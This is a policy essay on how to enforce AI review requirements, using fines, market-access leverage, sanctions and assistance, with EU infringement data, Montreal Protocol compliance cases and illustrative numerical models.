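There is some evidence that restricting app downloads can change a developer's behaviour. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data. The app returned in late April, after the company had changed its privacy terms. Pressure from a regulator in a mid-sized market had therefore changed a foreign developer's conduct in about ten weeks. However, South Koreans could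 still use DeepSeek's website during the suspension, and the changes concerned privacy paperwork, which is a much smaller burden than a delayed launch.

### When heavier fines keep members out

If developers or states can decline to join a scheme, it has to be attractive as well as strict. A larger fine discourages cheating, but honest members may also fear being fined by mistake.

Suppose membership is worth $500 million a year to a developer, mainly because it gives access to the members' markets, and that honest reviews cost $200 million. Before any fine, joining and secretly cheating would leave the developer $400 million better off than joining and complying. Suppose also that the scheme catches 50% of cheats and wrongly punishes 5% of honest members.

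Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, so the fine must exceed about $890 million to outweigh the $400 million gain from cheating. An honest member gains $300 million before the risk of a wrongful fine. That risk is 5%, so the developer will join only if the fine is below $6 billion. Any fine between these two amounts deters cheating and still leaves the developer better off joining.

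Now suppose the scheme catches only 15% of cheats and wrongly punishes 10% of honest members. Deterring cheats takes a fine above $8 billion, but honest developers stay out if the fine exceeds $3 billion, so no fine can both deter cheats and keep honest developers in. A $200 million penalty for staying out, such as a trade restriction, would raise the $3 billion limit to $5 billion, still below the $8 billion needed. Only better detection with fewer mistakes would make the scheme work.

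The numbers are invented, and the model assumes each developer calculates carefully and ignores what its rivals do. It still gives a reason to fund ways of telling violations from honest mistakes before debating the size of the fine. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to ratify a treaty.

The value of joining also depends on which countries have joined. If access to every major market is worth $800 million, and honest membership costs $250 million including the risk of a wrongful fine, a developer will join once member countries make up about 31% of the market. A country with 4% of the market can offer access worth only $32 million by itself.

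### Britain's fear of losing access

On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, gave the BBC a reason for not making independent testing of frontier models compulsory. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and as a result "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

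Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials feared a new regulator could cause the UK's AI Security Institute to lose its early access to some American models, which it tests before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models and to stop a model.

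A rough calculation suggests that developers would be more likely to delay a British launch than to leave the market. Suppose a developer earns 4% of its revenue in Britain and British testing takes six weeks. If it launches everywhere else on time, it loses about 0.05% of a year's revenue on each new model, far less than the 4% it would lose by leaving. If it had to hold back the launch worldwide, each delay would cost about 1.2%, and four releases a year would cost more than it earns in Britain. A British law should therefore not require a developer to wait before launching in other countries.

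Delaying a launch can still cause harm. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its first users in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions. That delay harmed few people, but a bank would be in real danger if it got a model for finding security flaws six weeks after foreign hackers did. Reynolds argued that Britain needs the newest technology to defend itself, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). An exemption for security teams would reduce this problem, though it would put an untested model into sensitive systems.

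Others in Britain disagree with Reynolds. A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before release, as aviation and drug companies do with their products. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. In September, the government's AI minister told Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In October, the government proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith (2026)). Such powers might upset foreign developers as much as a testing law would, so the fear of losing access cannot fully explain the government's position.

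The government prefers an international agreement. It wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter. A larger group would have much more leverage. If its members supplied 35% of a developer's revenue, the developer would lose more by leaving than by accepting even six worldwide delays a year, which would cost about 7%.

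### Sanctioning the leading AI powers

A country may have leverage over a developer but not over the developer's government. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies, days after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The companies would probably have paid the tax and stayed in Canada, but the US government could threaten Canada with much larger losses elsewhere. A country that blocked an American model because it had not been reviewed could face the same response.

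The older schemes rarely had to discipline the states that ran them. The United States threatened other countries' tankers and rates other countries' aviation authorities. In 2016, FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest possible grade for how well it let investigators find out who really owns a company, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States, so an AI treaty would most need to bind the country best able to enforce it.

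If an international body refused to certify the United States, its members would have to ban the best models or ignore their own rule. They could threaten to cut off chip supplies, since American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American protection, and a halt in supplies would damage every economy involved. China is more vulnerable to a ban on advanced chips, but becomes less so as it learns to make its own. An import ban would also do little against Chinese models that anyone can download.

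The United States and China could each agree to comply only as long as the other does. Many arms treaties have had no other penalty for cheating. This would deter cheating only if each country could quickly detect when the other skipped a review. Watching public releases would not be enough, because the most worrying model may be one that its developer uses only internally.

Domestic authorities have fewer of these problems. California can subpoena, sue and fine OpenAI without asking another government, and the company cannot easily move thousands of staff to avoid a review. State politicians may still hesitate to punish an industry that pays a large share of the state's taxes, and Congress could override state laws.

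## How assistance and sanctions work together

When a regulator finds that a review is missing, it rarely knows at first whether the party needs an assessor or should be fined. The European Union and the Montreal Protocol both handle this by starting with questions and help, then getting tougher if the violation continues.

### Why most EU cases end before court

Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, studied how the EU gets its member states to obey EU law. The process has four stages:

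1. Help. EU funds pay for some of the adjustment, new members get extra time, and the Commission publishes guidance on unclear rules.
2. Monitoring. The Commission makes its own checks and takes complaints from citizens, companies and campaign groups.
3. Legal action. After informal talks, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out its legal case, and finally goes to the EU's Court of Justice.
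4. Penalties. If a state ignores the court's judgment, the Commission repeats these steps and can ask for a daily fine.

Of the 1,900 cases that ended in 1999, 94% did so before the Commission went to court:

| When the case ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a formal notice | 763 | 40% |
| After the notice, before a reasoned opinion | 593 | 31% |
| After the opinion, before the Commission went to court | 435 | 23% |
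| In court, before a judgment | 40 | 2% |
| After the judgment, before a ruling on a fine | 69 | 4% |

Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states and took 11% of those cases to court. The share ranged from 3% for Denmark to 20% for Italy. From 1997 to 2000, it proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The court had to impose a fine only on Greece, over waste dumping in Crete.

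These figures alone don't show that the threat of a fine works. A case can end because the Commission misread the situation or struck a bargain, and 40% ended before any formal step. The period before fines is more informative. Until 1993 the Commission could respond to an ignored judgment only by suing again, and ignored judgments accumulated. Once fines were possible, governments began to settle these cases, including one against France over an eleven-year-old judgment.

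Other violations needed a practical solution. Finland's semi-autonomous Åland Islands make some of their own laws, and their delays put the whole country in breach. After Finland found a way to deal with these delays, new cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

Later work questions whether the managerial and enforcement models explain which states break the rules most. *Law and Order in the European Union* analysed violations from 1978 to 2002 and concluded that neither model could explain the differences between countries. How freely a government can act without its parliament also mattered. Sedelmeier (2009) points out that both models would have predicted serious compliance problems in the countries that joined the EU in 2004, and finds their actual record puzzling. These objections concern why states violate rules, so the four stages could still be a good way to respond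 to violations.

The EU also has an unusual advantage in the Commission, an independent prosecutor that opened more than 800 cases a year. The World Trade Organization, which relies on governments to sue each other, had about 30 a year. Governments rarely sue each other, because suing is expensive and invites retaliation.

### The ozone treaty's procedure

The Montreal Protocol has no such prosecutor, but its members use similar stages. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, a case can start in three ways:

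- Another member reports a concern in writing, with evidence.
- The secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, notices a possible violation in a member's data and cannot resolve it with that member, which normally has three months to reply.
- The member reports itself, explaining why it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

An Implementation Committee of ten member states then looks for the cause and for "an amicable solution". It can ask for more information but can visit a country only by invitation. It also exchanges information with the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, so the people judging a violation know what help the country has had. A state cannot help write the recommendation on its own case. The yearly meeting of all members makes the final decision and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

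In practice, the committee usually asks for an explanation and a plan of action with yearly limits. Libya's case shows how the members join a plan to funding. In 2013 Libya used 144 tonnes of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, when its limit was about 118 (the treaty weights these tonnes by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer). The members responded in 2015 with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/11*, which covered four things at once:

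- It recorded that the fund had approved $6.5 million for Libya.
- It set falling yearly limits that would bring Libya back into compliance by 2022.
- It promised further help as long as Libya kept to them.
- It cautioned that other countries might stop supplying HCFCs if Libya failed.

Libya met the limits and in March 2025 banned imports of equipment containing HCFCs. The committee still asked how much old equipment was in stock and which ministries were obeying the ban. Libya answered, and in November 2025 the members closed the case with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/11*.

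The result took ten years, and the non-compliance procedure may not have been its only cause. By 2025, equipment without HCFCs was cheaper in Libya and dominated sales, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Price is unlikely to help AI reviews in the same way, because doing a review will seldom cost less than skipping it.

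North Korea's case turned out differently. The country slightly exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019, and in 2020 it agreed to a similar plan, with a similar caution. But in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, the members made further help subject to UN Security Council resolutions on North Korea. North Korea had said from the start that its plan depended on outside help, and little seems to have arrived. The fund's total approvals for the country were $23.6 million by 2020 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, slightly less by the end of 2025.

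North Korea had promised to stop producing HCFCs by 2023 but made almost 25 tonnes that year. It did not answer several requests for an explanation. After two more cautions, the members suspended all trade in HCFCs with it in November 2025, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*. This was the first time they had suspended a country's rights under the non-compliance procedure, which they adopted in 1992. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and repeated that the promised help had never come, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). By July 2026 it had not reported its data for 2025.

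The sanction was well chosen because it doesn't depend on North Korea's own officials. The country used about 51 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 and made about 22, so net imports supplied the other 29 or so. If other countries obey the ban, its use will fall by more than half. An AI treaty could similarly ban sales of unreviewed high-risk systems to a country that persistently fails to review them. But such a ban would be much harder to enforce for software, and it wouldn't affect systems already in use.

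The procedure also depends on members agreeing on who should run it. *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dispute over one nomination to the committee kept delegates late into the final night. Five of the ten seats stayed empty until a special meeting in July 2026.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a poor country imports almost all its AI, and its review law covers 1,000 systems. Owners accept that the law applies to 50% of these systems. An assessor is available for 30% of those, and 70% of the resulting reviews finish before deployment. Owners report 60% of the finished reviews, someone checks 30% of the reports, and a bad result could change the decision in 50% of the checked cases. Only about nine systems, or 0.9%, get through all six steps. All the rates in this example are guesses.

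If a donor pays for enough assessors to cover 80% of systems and nothing else changes, the number rises to about 25, or 2.5%. That is a poor return on the donor's money. The country would need to improve the other steps too:

| Order | Change | Rate it raises | Who pays | Share through all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The law presumes that it covers listed uses, and large buyers of AI declare their systems every year | Acceptance, 50% to 90% | Buyers, and the state for a small registry | 1.7% |
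| 2 | Buyers send the registry a one-page report on each review | Reporting, 60% to 90% | Buyers, with software from a donor | 2.6% |
| 3 | Neighbouring countries share a pool of assessors, who read foreign reviews and add local tests | Assessors, 30% to 80% | An international fund for salaries, and vendors through a fee | 6.8% |
| 4 | Public bodies and banks may not pay a vendor until the review is complete | Reviews on time, 70% to 90% | Vendors, who wait for their money | 8.7% |
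| 5 | The registry hires staff to read the reports and repeat some tests | Checking, 30% to 60% | The fund at first, then a levy on vendors | 17% |
| 6 | The regulator can suspend a system or fine its owner | Power to act, 50% to 70% | The state | 24% |

The first two changes cost little, and the fund can learn from them how many assessors the country needs and what kind. Recruitment takes longest, so it should start at the same time. The payment rule must not take effect until the assessors are in place, or it would delay useful tools.

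Fines come last, but the law should specify them and their starting date from the first day, much as Libya received funding and a caution at the same time. Once fines begin, the regulator should fine an owner only if an assessor was available within a reasonable time, such as 60 days.

The assessors and the registry's staff (changes 3 and 5) would together raise the share to about 5%, as would the new duties and penalties without them. All six changes together would raise it to 24%. Because the formula multiplies the six rates, any two sets of improvements will do more together than their separate gains would suggest. The result is therefore not evidence for Tallberg's argument that help and enforcement work best in combination.

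Some of the conclusions depend heavily on the guesses. If assessors were already available for 60% of systems, the starting share would be 1.9%, and raising availability to 80% would increase it only to 2.5%. Paying for assessors would then be one of the least useful single changes instead of the most useful. The final share also depends on the guesses. It would be 12% if the country made every other improvement but checking stayed at 30%, and 11% if all six final rates were ten percentage points lower.

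We can be much more confident that no single change is enough. With the original guesses, a perfect supply of assessors would bring the share to only 3.2%. If every step started at 70%, perfecting one of them would raise the share from 12% to 17%.

The example is probably also too optimistic about how the steps affect each other. Owners who used to deny that the law applied to them are less willing to comply, so bringing them in lowers the average completion rate. Suppose the original 50% of owners finish 70% of their reviews on time, but the additional 40% finish only 30%. The average would fall from 70% to about 52%, even though the original owners did no worse. The payment rule would have to make up for that drop before it could raise the average above 70%.

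### Telling inability from unwillingness

Tallberg counts a violation as incapacity only if the central government could not have ensured compliance by its own decision, for example because a region controls the relevant law. A government that gives in to a lobby counts as unwilling, even if it calls itself unable. By this test, a state is unable to review a foreign developer's model properly if it cannot make the developer hand it over, and unwilling if it exempts its banks because they complained.

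Tallberg's test is harder to apply when a government has different priorities. Israel reported that it had used 4.3 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, above its limit of 1.6, and said that its defence and health services needed them during the war. It could presumably have stopped the imports, so the breach would count as a preference under the test, but it is quite different from a violation that a government hides. The committee asked Israel for a plan of action.

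Some apparent violations are only mistakes in the data. In November 2025 the members declared Zambia in breach over HFCs, greenhouse gases that the treaty now also limits. Zambia had blamed a typing error, but its first corrected figure was still over the limit. Later data showed that it had complied. By July 2026, corrected data or revised baselines had resolved eight such cases from the same year. Automatic penalties based on first reports would have punished several countries for data errors. AI registries will contain similar errors, especially in their first years.

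A party may also pretend that it can't comply, since that brings help and more time. Armenia's case shows one way to respond. Armenia wanted to raise its HFC baseline by 56%, which would have loosened its limits. It explained that it did not monitor trade within its customs union and that about 90% of purchases went through two online marketplaces in Russia. Some committee members were sympathetic, but the evidence covered only a small part of the increase. The committee pointed Armenia to an independent verification that the Multilateral Fund would pay for. A country with a real problem has more reason to accept such an offer than one that is exaggerating.

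An AI fund could likewise offer assessors instead of cash. Suppose 100 governments say they cannot do reviews, and 70 of them are telling the truth. If 90% of the honest governments accept the assessors and 30% of the others do, 28 governments will refuse. Of these, 21 are unwilling to do reviews and seven need help. Those seven might fear letting foreigners see a police or military system. A refusal should therefore lead to more questions before any penalty.

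Deciding how long a country should get to comply is harder. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, used almost twice its HFC limit in 2024. It blamed a volcanic eruption, the pandemic and the rebuilding that followed, and asked for a deadline of 2034. Many committee members thought that was too long, and one suggested 2029. Little evidence supported either date, which makes yearly limits more useful.

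### Sanctions that weaken the reviewers

The most obvious way to punish a poor country is to stop its aid. Tallberg cites research on environmental treaties which found that tough measures, especially withdrawing aid, worked when members used them. But if the fund in the example stopped paying for assessors and registry staff, and both rates fell back to 30%, the share of systems that got through every step would drop from 24% to less than 5%. The government might give in before that happened, but if it did not, the country would lose most of its reviews.

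A fund could reduce this risk by paying the reviewers' salaries for as long as they were allowed to work, and making only other benefits, such as free access to models or money for new computing centres, depend on progress. Ministers may care more about those benefits than about the salaries. If the government stopped the reviewers from working, the fund could safely end the salaries because they would no longer be funding any reviews.

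Sanctions imposed outside a treaty can also interfere with the assistance it promises. Other sanctions restricted the help North Korea received, so nobody can tell how it would have behaved with the full package. It may have broken its plan anyway, and it could have answered a letter without $20 million in help. An AI treaty could face the same problem if export controls kept computing equipment or advanced models from a country that needed them to test imported systems. Its members should agree on exemptions for reviewers before they write a plan that depends on those exemptions.

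### Would this work for AI?

Tallberg doubts that many other organisations could copy the EU. The EU's system grew over decades, as governments gave the Commission and the court independent powers, both institutions extended those powers, and citizens and companies kept bringing cases. Most governments do not want to give an international body that much power. He also notes that the EU's capacity problems were mostly slow legislation and fixable administrative gaps, and were much milder than those of many developing countries.

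The ozone treaty does cover the poorest countries, but its members report tonnes of chemicals, which a committee can compare with a limit. By the end of October 2025, 194 of 198 members had filed their data for 2024. A committee would have no such number for a missing AI review, so a global AI treaty would need its registry before a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's could do much.

The EU can test part of the approach soon, because the Commission can use the same legal stages against states that have not named their AI authorities. If most of them name one soon after a formal notice, that would suggest pressure works for a cheap administrative step, though not that the new authorities can do reviews. An international fund could test the more expensive steps. If more countries applied than it could afford to help, it could choose by lottery which got the full package first, then compare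 how many reviews each group completed.
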